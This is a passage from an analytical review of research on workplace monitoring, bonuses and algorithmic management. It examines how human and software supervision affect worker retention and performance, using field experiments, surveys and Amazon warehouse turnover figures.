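| Outcome | Extra monitoring | Signing bonus | Surprise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team manager's rating (0–100) | +3.1 (1.5) | −0.2 (1.1) | +0.7 (1.0) |
| Performance bonus, RMB a month | +23.3 (10.1) | +1.5 (5.8) | −4.0 (5.0) |
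| Hours worked a month | −11.2 (18.0) | +20.5 (6.6) | +32.9 (6.2) |
| Still employed at year-end, percentage points | −12.5 (5.0) | +18.7 (6.5) | +55.1 (8.1) |

By the end of December, 17% of workers at the comparison stations had left. The estimate implies that about 29.5% left the monitored stations, which is 14 more departures among 114 workers than at the comparison rate. The gap appeared about a week after the visits began, which fits with people disliking being watched. The follow-up lasted only about a month, so the study can't show whether the effect would have faded as workers got used to the visits or as those who objected left.

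Cai and colleagues call these departures quits, but they measured whether each worker was still employed, which would also count any dismissals. If the visits had helped the firm identify and remove weak workers, the people who left monitored stations should have been worse performers than those who left other stations. The researchers found no sign of this, although the test was imprecise.

The effect is surprisingly large for a small change in monitoring. Recorded visits by the monitoring staff rose by only 0.76 a week, and the researchers recovered completed forms for 29% of the workers at the chosen stations. If the visits affected only those workers, the share of them who left would have had to rise by 43 percentage points. Some forms may have gone missing, and some people left before the monitor reached them. Even so, the true effect may be towards the lower end of the 95% confidence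 interval, which runs from about 3 to 22 points.

The improvement in performance is also uncertain. Team managers kept the weekly records of visits, so when they rated workers, they could tell which stations were getting more attention. Performance bonuses depended partly on what monitoring staff wrote down, and an extra visit gave those staff another chance to notice good work.

By the study's estimates, monitoring lost the firm money. Recruiting, training and equipping a new worker cost 2,193 RMB, so the extra departures cost 274 RMB per monitored worker, while better work was worth about 116 RMB. That left a loss of 158 RMB per worker, or about 175 RMB including the monitors' time. The visits would have paid for themselves if they had lowered retention by less than about 4.5 points, and an effect that small is within the margin of error.

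### Did the bonus really keep people?

The bonuses seem to have had the opposite effect to monitoring. People who received them worked longer hours and stayed longer, but their performance didn't improve. However, they had to repay the money if they quit before the end of December 2023, which was also when the researchers measured retention. A worker who wanted to leave in mid-December could keep 1,600 RMB by waiting two weeks. Like the training contracts for truck drivers, the bonus penalised early departure, so higher retention doesn't show that people liked the job more.

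The 55-point effect of the surprise bonus is also misleading. Only people who had lasted a month could receive it, but the comparison group included 73 people who had left before then. If the reported comparison figure of 38% covers the 129 workers who got neither bonus, about 49 of them stayed until the end of the year. Those 49 must have been among the 56 who were still there when the firm paid the surprise bonus. About 88% of the 56 therefore stayed without it, so the bonus could have raised retention by at most about 12 points.

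The same problem makes the signing bonus look more effective, because the comparison group leaves out the 44 surprise recipients, who had already stayed through the riskiest month. If 88% of all 100 workers who stayed through that month would have remained without a bonus, about 51% of the original group would have been there at year-end. The signing bonus would then have raised retention by roughly six points instead of 19, and chance could easily explain an effect that small. Cai and colleagues note that early leavers may explain why the surprise bonus had the larger effect, but they still use the full 55 points to calculate that bonus's benefits.

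The monitoring result doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers counted everyone who worked at the 79 stations when the firm made the random choice.

The theory of compensating differentials suggests that money can make up for monitoring. In a later summary of the study, Cai and colleagues write that the bonus partly offset the rise in quitting among people who were monitored and also received the bonus. The paper's own tests of the combination cover performance, hours and earnings, and show no clear interaction.

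### From a monitor with a form to software

Software could irritate workers less from day to day than a monitor standing next to them, because they may forget that it is logging their tasks. It can also record the whole week, while a monitor's visit covers eight minutes of it. The human monitors could explain what a worker was doing wrong, and Cai and colleagues think this guidance probably improved the quality of the work. Software that only counts errors might make workers quit without improving their work.

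The extra visits may also have felt like an accusation, because only some stations got them. A system that covers a whole plant wouldn't single anyone out. The researchers tested for this reaction by checking whether monitored workers responded differently when more of the neighbouring stations were also getting extra visits. They found no difference in job satisfaction, sense of fair treatment, ratings or hours, but they didn't run this test on departures.

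The effect of a personal rating seems more likely to carry over to software. The form scored individual workers, even on their attitude, and they couldn't opt out. Call-scoring software does much the same to call-centre agents on every call. How agents react will probably depend on what happens after a bad score. The car workers had reason to worry, because the plant already fined people for mistakes that monitors recorded.

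An employer might not notice such a reaction in a staff survey. Job satisfaction was almost the same at monitored and unmonitored stations, with a difference of −0.07 on the researchers' index (standard error 0.18). The survey reached current staff and some of the new hires who had quit, but no experienced workers who had left, so it may have missed those who hated the visits most.

### Where monitoring had no clear cost

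*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined software for detecting employee theft, which five firms introduced at different dates across 392 restaurants. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because workers changed their behaviour rather than because the restaurants replaced them.

The study shows that firms can benefit from monitoring without changing their staff, but not whether monitoring makes more people quit. If the software had driven out equal shares of honest and dishonest waiters, and the restaurants had replaced them with similar people, turnover would have risen without explaining any of the fall in theft.

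There are still reasons to expect a milder reaction than in the car plant. Pierce and colleagues found that legitimate earnings from tips rose, so waiters who didn't steal may have gained from the software. The software also looked only for theft, which most people accept that an employer may police. A program that timed how long each waiter spent talking to customers might be much less popular.

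Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, devised a way to put a monetary value on monitoring. They hired people in 12 villages in Malawi to sort dried beans for a day at a time, paid by the unit. Each participant first named the lowest rate she would accept, from 5 to 25 kwacha a unit, and then drew a rate at random. If the draw was at least as high as her minimum, she worked at the drawn rate; otherwise she didn't work that day. Naming a rate above her true minimum couldn't raise her pay and could lose her the day's work, so she had good reason to be honest.

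Half the participants learned before naming their rate that someone would check the quality of their work. If a sample contained three or more errors, they would have to correct the batch without extra pay. Checking cut errors by around a third. It also slowed people down, so they sorted 6% to 9% fewer units and earned less per day at any given rate. But they didn't ask for a higher rate than people whose pay didn't depend on quality. Being monitored one day had no effect on whether they came back the next.

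One possible reason is that the checks made the rules clearer. Casual workers elsewhere in Malawi told the researchers that employers often inspected their work and imposed severe penalties, such as withholding a whole day's pay. A known limit of two errors may have seemed fairer than a vague demand for good work. Guiteras and Jack also suggest that some people may not have thought about the checks when they named their rate.

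The result may not apply to long-term jobs. Workers can put up with an inspector more easily for a day than for a year, and people in these villages had few other ways to earn cash. The monitors also checked the beans rather than the person sorting them. Software that tests a finished product may cause less resentment than software that tracks how often someone leaves her workstation, even if both raise quality by the same amount.

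The type of work also matters. Ranganathan (2015), in *Every Stitch You Make*, studied an Indian garment factory that installed electronic tracking on only some production lines. Productivity rose where workers saw their work as a chore and fell where they identified with it. These results cover output, not exits, so they don't show whether workers who took pride in their work left or did less. They do suggest that monitoring can damage the motivation of workers an employer would particularly want to keep.

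### Removing control from skilled workers

An experiment in Germany tested the effect of removing controls. For *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) worked with a bakery chain of 145 shops that used 22 checklists. They asked staff which checklists took a lot of time and did little good. The firm then removed two of these from a random half of its shops for ten months, starting in April 2021.

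Employees had to sign one list every day to confirm that they had followed instructions such as smiling at customers and handling the doughnuts correctly. Many found it insulting. The other list was a daily log of things like the cash in each till, sold-out products and messages for the next shift. Head office rarely looked at the completed forms, but staff could be fired for falsifying them.

Sales rose by 2.7%, though this result was only marginally significant. There was no overall effect on attrition, which was about 2% a month, but the effect varied with workers' training. Monthly attrition fell by 0.44 percentage points (35%) among workers who had completed a three-year apprenticeship and rose by 0.64 points (20%) among untrained workers, a statistically significant difference.

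Shop managers accounted for most of the fall in resignations among trained staff. Four managers quit in the shops without the two lists, compared with ten in the other shops. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven between two equal groups about 18% of the time. The researchers' analysis, which adjusts for differences between shops and managers, gives somewhat stronger evidence.

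Trained workers already knew how to do the job, so they saw the lists mainly as a sign that the firm didn't trust them. Untrained workers may have relied on the lists for guidance. Software that gives step-by-step instructions could likewise keep beginners and drive away experienced staff while total turnover stays the same. That would be a bad exchange for the bakery, because Friebel and colleagues put the cost of replacing a trained worker at €6,000 and an untrained one at €720.

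More untrained bakers left when their firm removed lists telling them what to do, and more car workers left when their plant added forms rating how well they had done their work. Both the lists and the forms were controls, so the results seem to conflict, but a new worker may welcome instructions and still resent being scored.

The researchers found no sign that the benefit came from saving time. Filling in the two lists had taken workers about 70 minutes a week, but sales didn't rise more in shops that had spent longer on the daily log. Staff did report more trust and commitment. Perceived trust rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, according to *When Checklists Backfire*, RFBerlin's summary of the study. A firm that replaces a paper checklist with automatic tracking would save the same time but might not gain any trust.

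The letter announcing the change may have contributed to the effect. In it, the firm's chief operating officer told the chosen shops that "we trust you" to keep following the rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the letter from that of fewer forms. But trust was still higher half a year later, so the letter alone is an unlikely explanation.

After the trial, the firm dropped the insulting list everywhere and brought back the daily log, which many managers had found useful. Once all shops had the same rules, the original treatment group lost its advantage in trained workers' attrition, and its rate was 0.46 points higher than the other shops'. This difference could be chance, or removing the lists may have delayed some departures instead of preventing them.

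### What managers do to keep people

The bakery experiment also showed that human managers can know things about their staff that aren't in the firm's records. Before the trial, Friebel and colleagues asked the 15 regional managers to predict in which shops removing the lists would work. Sales rose by 5% and trained workers' attrition fell by about two-thirds in the shops they picked, while neither changed in the others. Standard data on the shops, such as staff tenure and past sales, explained only about 14% of the variation in the predictions. The managers often mentioned that a team communicated well or disliked bureaucracy, information that would not have been available to a program relying on sales and staff records.

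Managers can also reduce quitting when asked. In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov report on a large retail chain whose chief executive asked managers in randomly chosen stores to "do what they can" to keep staff. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter. The effect lasted nine months before fading, and returned after a reminder.

The managers spent more time on staff matters and less on customers. Employees noticed more attention and support, according to the researchers' 2018 working paper. Sales didn't change, perhaps because the benefits of a more stable team made up for the time managers took away from customers. The effect faded, which suggests managers found it hard to keep this up alongside their other duties.

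In an earlier trial at a large Chinese car manufacturer, described in *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, Cai and Wang (2020) had workers in a randomly chosen half of 76 production teams rate their manager every month for eight months. The workers anonymously scored managers on organisation, fairness, openness to suggestions, adaptability and empathy. For the first six months, these ratings made up 20% of the manager's performance score, which affected bonuses and promotion.

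Workers in the teams chosen to rate their managers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to leave over about a year. In the whole sample, 10.7% left. If the two groups were the same size, about 14% left the ordinary teams and 8% left the teams that rated their managers, a fall of roughly 45%. Performance scores in the rating teams also rose by about 2%. Workers who stayed didn't become more productive, so Cai and Wang attribute the gain to having fewer inexperienced replacements.

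Follow-up evidence suggests that the ratings changed how managers behaved, rather than just making workers happier by giving them a say. A few months after the ratings ended, Cai and Wang asked people what they remembered of them. Results were better where managers remembered the ratings, but workers' own awareness of them made no difference. Workers also said that their managers encouraged them more, criticised them less and showed more empathy. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people's memories of the ratings were not randomly assigned.

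The change outlasted the bonus incentive. In teams that had used the ratings, even people who joined after the ratings had ended reported more encouragement from managers. Monitoring a boss can therefore help to keep workers, at least if the boss responds to what the workers say.

### When software takes over the manager's role

The logit model described earlier allows a rough comparison of these effects. In the first car plant, the extra visits lowered the value of staying by about 0.7, though the true figure could be as small as 0.2. The retail managers' efforts raised it by 0.2 to 0.3, and letting workers rate their managers raised it by about 0.6. The workforces were very different, so these figures can't predict what would happen in any one firm. But they suggest that how a manager treats people can matter about as much as how closely the firm monitors them.

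The retail managers had to spend less time with customers to spend more with their staff. A store that automated its stock orders and rotas might reduce quitting as much without taking time from customers, provided it kept its managers and asked them to spend the freed time on staff. If it cut the number of managers instead, a reminder from the chief executive might achieve much less.

Workers could rate software too, but a low score for empathy won't motivate a program the way embarrassment or concern about promotion might motivate a manager. The ratings will lead to improvements only if someone reads them and has the authority to change how the software assigns work or judges people. An employer could also set the software to reduce quitting, for example by giving more weight to people's preferred shifts. That might help, but the trials can't show whether it would replace the encouragement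 and support that employees noticed from human managers.

The trials also don't show how many people would quit if they lost their manager. They measured the effect of existing managers paying more attention to their staff, and losing the ordinary amount of attention could do more harm than adding extra does good. The effect would also depend on the manager. Workers in the rating trial stayed longer partly because their managers criticised them less, and a team with a harsh boss might be relieved to get its instructions from software.

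## How people respond when the boss is an algorithm: controlled comparisons

The monitors in the car plant were people. Other researchers have kept the work the same and changed whether a person or an algorithm appears to assign, judge or control it. Their results conflict. Warehouse workers were faster when they thought an algorithm had set their tasks, while debt collectors brought in less money when they thought an algorithm had judged their calls. None of the experiments shows whether people quit more under software, and several lasted less than an hour.

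### Software that assigns the work

In 2019, Bing Bai and colleagues studied 50 pickers, who collect ordered goods from the shelves, at an Alibaba warehouse in China. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, an algorithm set every list of about 20 items, but half of the pickers received their lists from a manager, which implied that the manager had a say in their workload. The other half scanned a barcode to get their lists. The two groups' lists were equally difficult.

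Over two weeks, the barcode group was 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjusting for workers' characteristics, workload and the time of day. The pickers considered assignment by algorithm fairer, and the gain was largest among those who cared most about fairness.

A second field experiment had a similar result. However, the pickers normally took a printed list from a pile on a table. Being handed one by a manager may have felt like closer supervision, and if so, the manager slowed people down and the algorithm had little effect. The workers were also paid by the hour, so the faster group earned no more money. If the warehouse had made the new speed its target, the workers might have thought the system was less fair.

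Workers may also care whether they can refuse what the software proposes. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Kyung describes a field experiment with members of a large delivery riders' union in Asia. Some riders had to take the orders an algorithm gave them, some chose from a list it recommended, and the rest worked without it. Riders who chose from the list took longer over deliveries than those who had to take the algorithm's orders, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more autonomous and more proficient than either other group.

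The comparison with riders who had no algorithm is more surprising, because it suggests that recommendations can increase a worker's sense of control. That would give riders a reason to stay with the app, though Kyung analysed delivery times and profits, not whether riders left. A platform that cares mostly about speed may still prefer to give riders no choice.

### Software that gives feedback

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the quality of AI feedback from people's reaction to its source. In their experiment, 265 recent recruits at an Asian financial company phoned borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans. Every day for a month, each recruit got an email listing mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggesting better wording. Either AI or an experienced manager wrote the feedback, and the company told each recruit,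 at random, that it came from one or the other, whether or not this was true.

The table shows how much the average recruit collected per day, in local currency (10,000 was worth about $1,400).

| Who wrote the feedback | Recruits told it was a manager | Recruits told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| Manager | 10,489 | 9,994 |

Recruits who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more on average than those who received feedback from managers, whatever the company told them about its source. Those who thought their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who thought it came from a manager. A company that openly replaced its managers' feedback with AI feedback would therefore gain about 7%, roughly half of what it would gain if it told recruits the feedback came from managers.

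The AI and the managers each assessed five calls a day per recruit, but the AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. Recruits told that the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. They worried about this even though the human resources department, not the feedback team, decided whom to promote or dismiss.

Knowing that the feedback came from AI did less harm to people who had been at the company longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that firms might use AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices. But nobody in the trial had worked there for more than seven months, so it provides little evidence about veterans. The results suggest that the reaction is worst among the newest staff, who are also the most likely to quit.

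Nobody left during the month. Industry estimates imply that contact centres lose 7% of their workers a month, which would have been about 19 of the 265. The company may have had unusually low turnover, or the trial may have included only people who completed the month. Either way, the trial can't show whether fear of replacement led anyone to quit later.

### Being judged by software

People seem to mind an algorithm more when it judges them than when it helps or organises them. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 American students to invent theme parks during a video call. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. When the students then worked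 alone, those monitored by the supposed AI produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the others. The students in the AI group were also more likely to criticise the monitoring (31% compared with 7%).

In that experiment, the assistant spoke to the students, while the AI message was written. A second experiment, with 117 people, removed this difference, and the gap in the number of ideas narrowed to 6.2 versus 7.7.

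Schlund and Zitek also asked 814 adults to imagine working in telephone sales and rate their intention to quit from 1 to 7. When the company analysed calls to evaluate performance, the average was 5.20 if an algorithm did the analysis and 4.92 if a person did. When the analysis was meant to help staff develop, the averages were 4.34 and 4.55. Both differences between algorithm and person could be due to chance. The purpose of the analysis had a larger effect, especially with an algorithm, where the average was 0.86 points lower for development than for evaluation.

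An employer could call its scoring software a coaching tool, but real workers would soon stop believing the label if managers used the scores against them.

Judgement by software may also make workers less willing to help each other. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes an experiment with a German van-rental company and about 1,000 online gig workers. The workers wrote advertising slogans while either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated them. Both groups wrote equally good slogans, but when the researchers then asked them to advise others on the task, the workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality.

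In a follow-up with imagined workplaces, people were less willing to help when managers used an algorithm to evaluate performance, but not when managers used one for scheduling. If the same thing happens in permanent jobs, new hires could lose tips from colleagues when they most need them, and a firm that tracks only individual output wouldn't notice. The gig workers had no colleagues in the usual sense, though. In a survey of logistics workers, the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness was weaker among people who regularly socialised with others at work.

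### Lower pay without resentment

An algorithm may also provoke less anger than a person who makes the same decision. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 people to work in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

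Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that rated people by fixed rules paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet workers considered it just as fair, and their motivation didn't fall significantly. A second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents. Workers considered it less fair and became less motivated.

Dong and colleagues warn that software could exploit workers without causing the protests that restrain human managers. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated fall in motivation was 0.07 under the rule-based AI and 0.14 under the harsher one. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, so the two AIs may have had the same effect.

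The pay cut was also tiny. Losing 40% of the bonus cost the average worker 33 cents, or about 4% of total pay, because everyone also received $7.80 for taking part. Workers couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't discover that human managers paid more. The rule-based AI also wasn't clearly more likely than a human to rate people below their own estimate of their skill. The main difference was that it rarely rated them above that estimate, and few people resent not getting a higher rating than they expected.

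Employees can compare their pay with a friend's or with a job advert. Someone who thinks a low wage is nobody's fault can still leave for a higher one, so people who calmly accept an algorithm's decision won't necessarily stay.

### Who imposes the minimum?

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an experiment in which 244 participants, nearly all students, earned money by dragging sliders to the middle of a line in five 90-second rounds. In some rounds they had to reach a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on their group, or earn nothing. For about half of the workers, another participant who profited from their work decided whether to impose the minimum. For the rest, an algorithm decided at random, although the workers didn't know it was random.

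When a person made the decision, workers with a minimum placed 2.4 more sliders per round than those without one, compared with an average of about 28. The minimum had no significant effect when the algorithm made the decision. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a laboratory experiment by Strobel in which employees also chose to work harder when a human manager, rather than an automated process, set the threshold for a bonus.

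However, workers who faced a minimum did equally well under a person and an algorithm. Those without a minimum placed about two more sliders under the algorithm. The algorithm's group had already been 1.7 sliders ahead in a practice round before anyone faced a minimum, so chance differences between the groups may explain most of this gap. The human bosses also chose when to impose the minimum, while the algorithm imposed it at random.

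The workers then played a game in which they could entrust some of their money to their boss. Those controlled by a person were less likely to hand over any. Human control was therefore associated with higher output but lower trust, which is another reason not to judge from output whether people are content to stay. As in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the workers could not leave for a better boss.

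### Does it help to keep a person involved?

Many employers use software to advise managers rather than replace them. Some workers in the Minecraft experiment had a human manager who saw the rule-based AI's recommendations. They earned 26 cents a round, and a disappointing rating seemed as unfair to them as one from a manager without AI. If people react less angrily to software than to a human manager, that difference may disappear when a manager presents the software's decisions as their own.

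Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate imaginary workplaces that were identical except for who monitored safety. Participants expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful under AI than under a human supervisor, and adding a supervisor to the AI didn't help. They thought AI monitoring would be less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity, but about as effective at keeping people safe.

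The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a small trial with a more encouraging result. Employees planned their day in advance 44% of the time with an AI manager, 45% with a human manager and 72% with both. The extra attention from having two coaches may explain the improvement. Whether a second manager helps workers or only evaluates them may matter more than whether a human is formally in charge.

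### Why the results conflict

Workers' responses depend partly on what they think a human manager would have done. Software seems fair compared with a manager who might have favourites, especially for simple tasks such as handing out lists. It seems worse when good judgement depends on context. One student, for example, complained that the AI monitor had gone off while people were still trying to think.

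In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three worked under a human or AI manager who gave an award to the best performer. Participants had no strong preference at first, but their views changed significantly after the award. Workers' opinions of scoring software before its first round of bonuses may therefore not reliably predict their opinions afterwards.

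Several of the experiments changed only what people believed about their boss. The students' AI was a video-call account, and both groups of pickers had the same algorithm. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out much of what distinguishes software from a manager in practice. The debt-collection company, for example, deliberately limited its AI to as many calls as a manager could check, although it could have analysed far more. If constant scoring makes people quit, an experiment that equalises the amount of monitoring will not detect that effect.

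The table shows how long people spent under each boss and what the researchers learned about leaving.

| Experiment | Participants | Time under the boss | Evidence on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Anderson Review | 50 warehouse pickers | Two weeks | None reported |
| Tong and colleagues | 265 debt collectors | One month | Nobody left |
| TUM School of Management | About 1,000 gig workers | One task | None reported |
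| Schlund and Zitek, sales job | 814 adults | None; they imagined the job | Stated intention to quit |
| Dong and colleagues | 382 Minecraft players | 30 minutes | None reported |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | 244 participants, mostly students | Seven and a half minutes | None; workers couldn't change boss |

### What a short task can say about quitting

A short task can show how people first react to a boss and which features cause that reaction, but not how they will feel months later. Someone who dislikes the manager in a 40-minute game can put up with it until the end and collect the fee, whereas a call-centre agent who dislikes her scores must decide whether to keep facing them every working day. Irritation that seems trivial in the first hour may fade or build up over a year.

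*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in which people reported no significant difference between AI and human managers in motivation, fairness or future commitment. In five other studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, people felt they had lower status under an algorithm. Even a small loss of status could matter to an employee whose colleagues know that an algorithm manages her, though it may not matter to someone who will never meet the manager again.

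Even a correct finding of no average effect wouldn't rule out more quitting. In the logit model, workers whose value of staying exceeds their outside option by 3 have a monthly quit hazard of 4.7%. Suppose an algorithmic boss lowers the value of staying by 1.5 for a tenth of them and raises it by about 0.17 for everyone else. The average value doesn't change, but the hazard rises to 5.5% because the workers who dislike the change become much more likely to leave. An experiment that reports only average fairness or motivation wouldn't detect this increase.

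### What would people pay to avoid surveillance?

Choosing between jobs is closer to the decision to quit. *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work* (Lewis, 2023) surveyed 2,614 current and former clients of an employment centre in Massachusetts. They chose between two imaginary jobs in up to nine rounds, with wages and conditions varied at random. In both jobs, the employer tracked the quality of work and weekly productivity. In some, the employer also used audio, video, GPS and software to monitor when, where and how people worked, including their conversations with colleagues.

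The method puts a price on surveillance by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of pay:

chance of choosing job A = a + b × (difference in surveillance) + g × (difference in log wages)

The value of surveillance, as a share of wages, is roughly b / g. For example, if surveillance makes people 20 percentage points less likely to choose a job, and 10% more pay makes them 12.5 points more likely, surveillance is as bad as a 16% pay cut. Lewis's average estimate was also 16%. A job at $25 an hour with this surveillance would be about as attractive as one at $21 without it. By comparison, people valued the option to work remotely at 13% of wages and a union at 3%.

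The estimate is for extreme surveillance, and listening to private conversations may account for much of it. The Malawian bean sorters, who made real choices about paid work, asked for no extra money when someone checked only the finished product. Only about 3% of people who received Lewis's survey answered it, and only 9% of respondents said software tracked their devices at work, so most were guessing how they would feel.

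Lewis compared more surveillance with less, regardless of who carried it out, so the 16% doesn't show how much people would pay for a human boss either. Nikolova did compare AI with a human supervisor. People expected to like the AI-supervised job less, but there was no consistent sign that they thought it should pay more.

People also varied considerably in how much they disliked surveillance. A new firm that recruited those who minded least could therefore offer less extra pay than the average suggests, but a firm that introduced surveillance to existing staff couldn't count on them minding so little.

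Most applicants who had a choice in the Philippine hiring experiment picked the AI interviewer, but they were choosing an interviewer for one phone call, not a manager. *AI as Manager and Job Preferences* (2025), a field experiment registered that September, addresses preferences about management more directly. It is designed to have people evaluate a mix of real and hypothetical job offers that differ in how the work is managed. The experiment could show which jobs people would take, though some who accept an algorithmic boss may change their minds after a few months.

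## Warehouses, delivery platforms and automated scheduling: turnover where software already manages

Some employers, most famously Amazon in its warehouses, have used software to manage workers for years, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. Amazon's warehouses lose workers at a very high rate, but Amazon differs from other employers in so many ways that the rate alone can't show what the software contributes. The evidence on departures is better for scheduling, where unstable hours seem to make people quit, although managers can create unstable hours without any software.

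### How a warehouse tracks its workers' pace

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe the tracking system in Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers between September 2020 and June 2022. She also interviewed 16 workers, each from a different site. She had no access to the warehouses, so the description relies on workers' accounts.

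At the start of a shift, a worker scans the barcode on her badge to log in. If her job is to put goods on shelves, she scans an item, scans the shelf, puts the item there and starts on the next one. The system records the time of each scan and calculates her rate, the number of items she handles per hour. Some workstations display this rate all day, and managers can check it on their laptops.

According to the workers' online discussions, a new picker had to collect more than 200 items an hour, or one in less than 18 seconds. In peak season the target was 420, or one in less than nine seconds. One worker said managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless they accepted her excuse.

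If the system receives no scan for a few minutes, it records "time off task". A manager then asks the worker what happened. He can clear the record if he believes her, or give her a verbal warning, which he may later escalate. One worker said that more than two hours off task meant instant dismissal. The worker can't ignore the system, because a bad record can cost her the job.

Amazon's French warehouses used similar tools. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. One indicator flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more. Another, the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. The French privacy regulator found these two indicators and a third illegal, as EDPB's *Employee monitoring* reports, and originally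 fined Amazon €32 million. Amazon called the regulator's conclusions "factually incorrect", according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

Workers managed by software still depend on human managers. When a conveyor belt stops or a scanner logs a worker out, her rate falls through no fault of her own, and she needs a manager to correct the record. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees found that the system had recorded an hour of his work as a break. His manager believed him, but he thought that colleagues on worse terms with management might not be believed. If such a colleague quit over an unfair warning, both the software and the manager would have contributed to the departure.

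### Playing games with the numbers

Workers told Cheon about many tricks for raising their rate. A picker with a slow route could log out for five minutes, wait for the system to give the route to someone else, then log back in and hope for a better one. Another worker printed copies of the shelf and item barcodes so she could scan them all without walking between shelves. A worker with ten identical books scanned one ten times, then shelved the whole pile.

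Workers used other tricks to get a little rest. They left one item unscanned until the end of a break, because the system measured the break from one scan to the next. A worker who needed the toilet could ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for her before the system recorded her as idle.

Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory in the 1970s. Burawoy and his coworkers there became absorbed in beating their quotas, which made dull work more satisfying but also produced more for the employer. Most of the Amazon tricks similarly give workers some control over their day while keeping them focused on the company's target rate.

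The games might help people stay in a job that would otherwise be unbearable. If so, a software update that closed the loopholes could make more of them quit, even if the official targets didn't change. But some tricks make the job worse for other workers. The picker who gets rid of a slow route passes it to a colleague. And if managers base targets on recorded rates, a few people with printed barcodes could raise the target for everyone.

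Some workers complied, speeding up after a break to recover their rate. Others avoided work by hiding in the toilets or using a false GPS location to clock in from elsewhere. Cheon and Erickson report dismissals for some of this behaviour but have no findings on quitting. Their interviewees had worked at Amazon for between six months and five years, so the interviews missed people who had left within weeks, perhaps because they hated the system or couldn't keep up.

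### How many people leave Amazon's warehouses?

Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly warehouse staff every week even before the pandemic, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Marketplace's *Is Amazon's high turnover a huge red flag* (2021). That is roughly 150% a year. Amazon responded that attrition was "only one data point" (The Independent, *Staff turnover at Amazon warehouses is staggeringly high, according to NYT investigation*). In 2022, Fortune published figures from a leaked Amazon memo.

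Two other estimates come from NELP, an American group that campaigns for low-paid workers. It had no access to Amazon's staff records, so it used public data on all warehouse workers in counties where Amazon was a large employer. The Californian estimate is from NELP's *Amazon's Disposable Workers*.

| Period | Workers | Yearly turnover | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Warehouse workers in Californian counties with Amazon sites | Just over 100% | 83% for warehouse workers across California |
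| 2019 | Amazon, from the leaked memo | 123% | 46% in US transport and warehousing |
| Before the pandemic | Amazon's hourly warehouse staff, from the Times | About 150% | Nearly double similar businesses |
| 2020 | Amazon, from the leaked memo | 159% | 59% in US transport and warehousing |
| 2020 | Warehouse workers in five New Jersey counties | 124% | Almost double non-Amazon warehouses in the state |

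Even with annual turnover of 150%, some workers can stay for a year. If every worker had the same 3% chance of leaving each week, 21% of those employed in January would still be there a year later. The real share is probably higher, because new hires account for many of the departures.

The figures combine quits and dismissals, but another leaked document, covering the whole company in 2021 from warehouse workers to vice-presidents, gives a rough idea of the split. Regretted attrition, which Engadget explains as workers choosing to leave, made up 69.5% to 81.3% of departures, depending on job level. Only one in three new hires stayed for 90 days or more.

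If the lowest of those shares applied to the warehouses in 2020, quits alone would have equaled about 110% of the workforce. That is nearly twice the total turnover in the wider sector, so dismissals probably don't explain most of the gap. But the leaked figures are from 2019 to 2021, and conditions may have changed since.

### Why the turnover doesn't show what the software did

Seasonal hiring can produce a high turnover rate without anyone disliking the job. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 permanent workers hires 600 more for two months before Christmas, so its average headcount for the year is 1,100. If all 600 leave in January and no permanent worker does, turnover is 55%. Rapid growth has a similar effect because new hires leave sooner. Amazon took on around 350,000 new warehouse and delivery workers in 2020, according to Axios' *Amazon's relentless worker churn* (2021), and some had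 come from restaurants and theatres that might later reopen.

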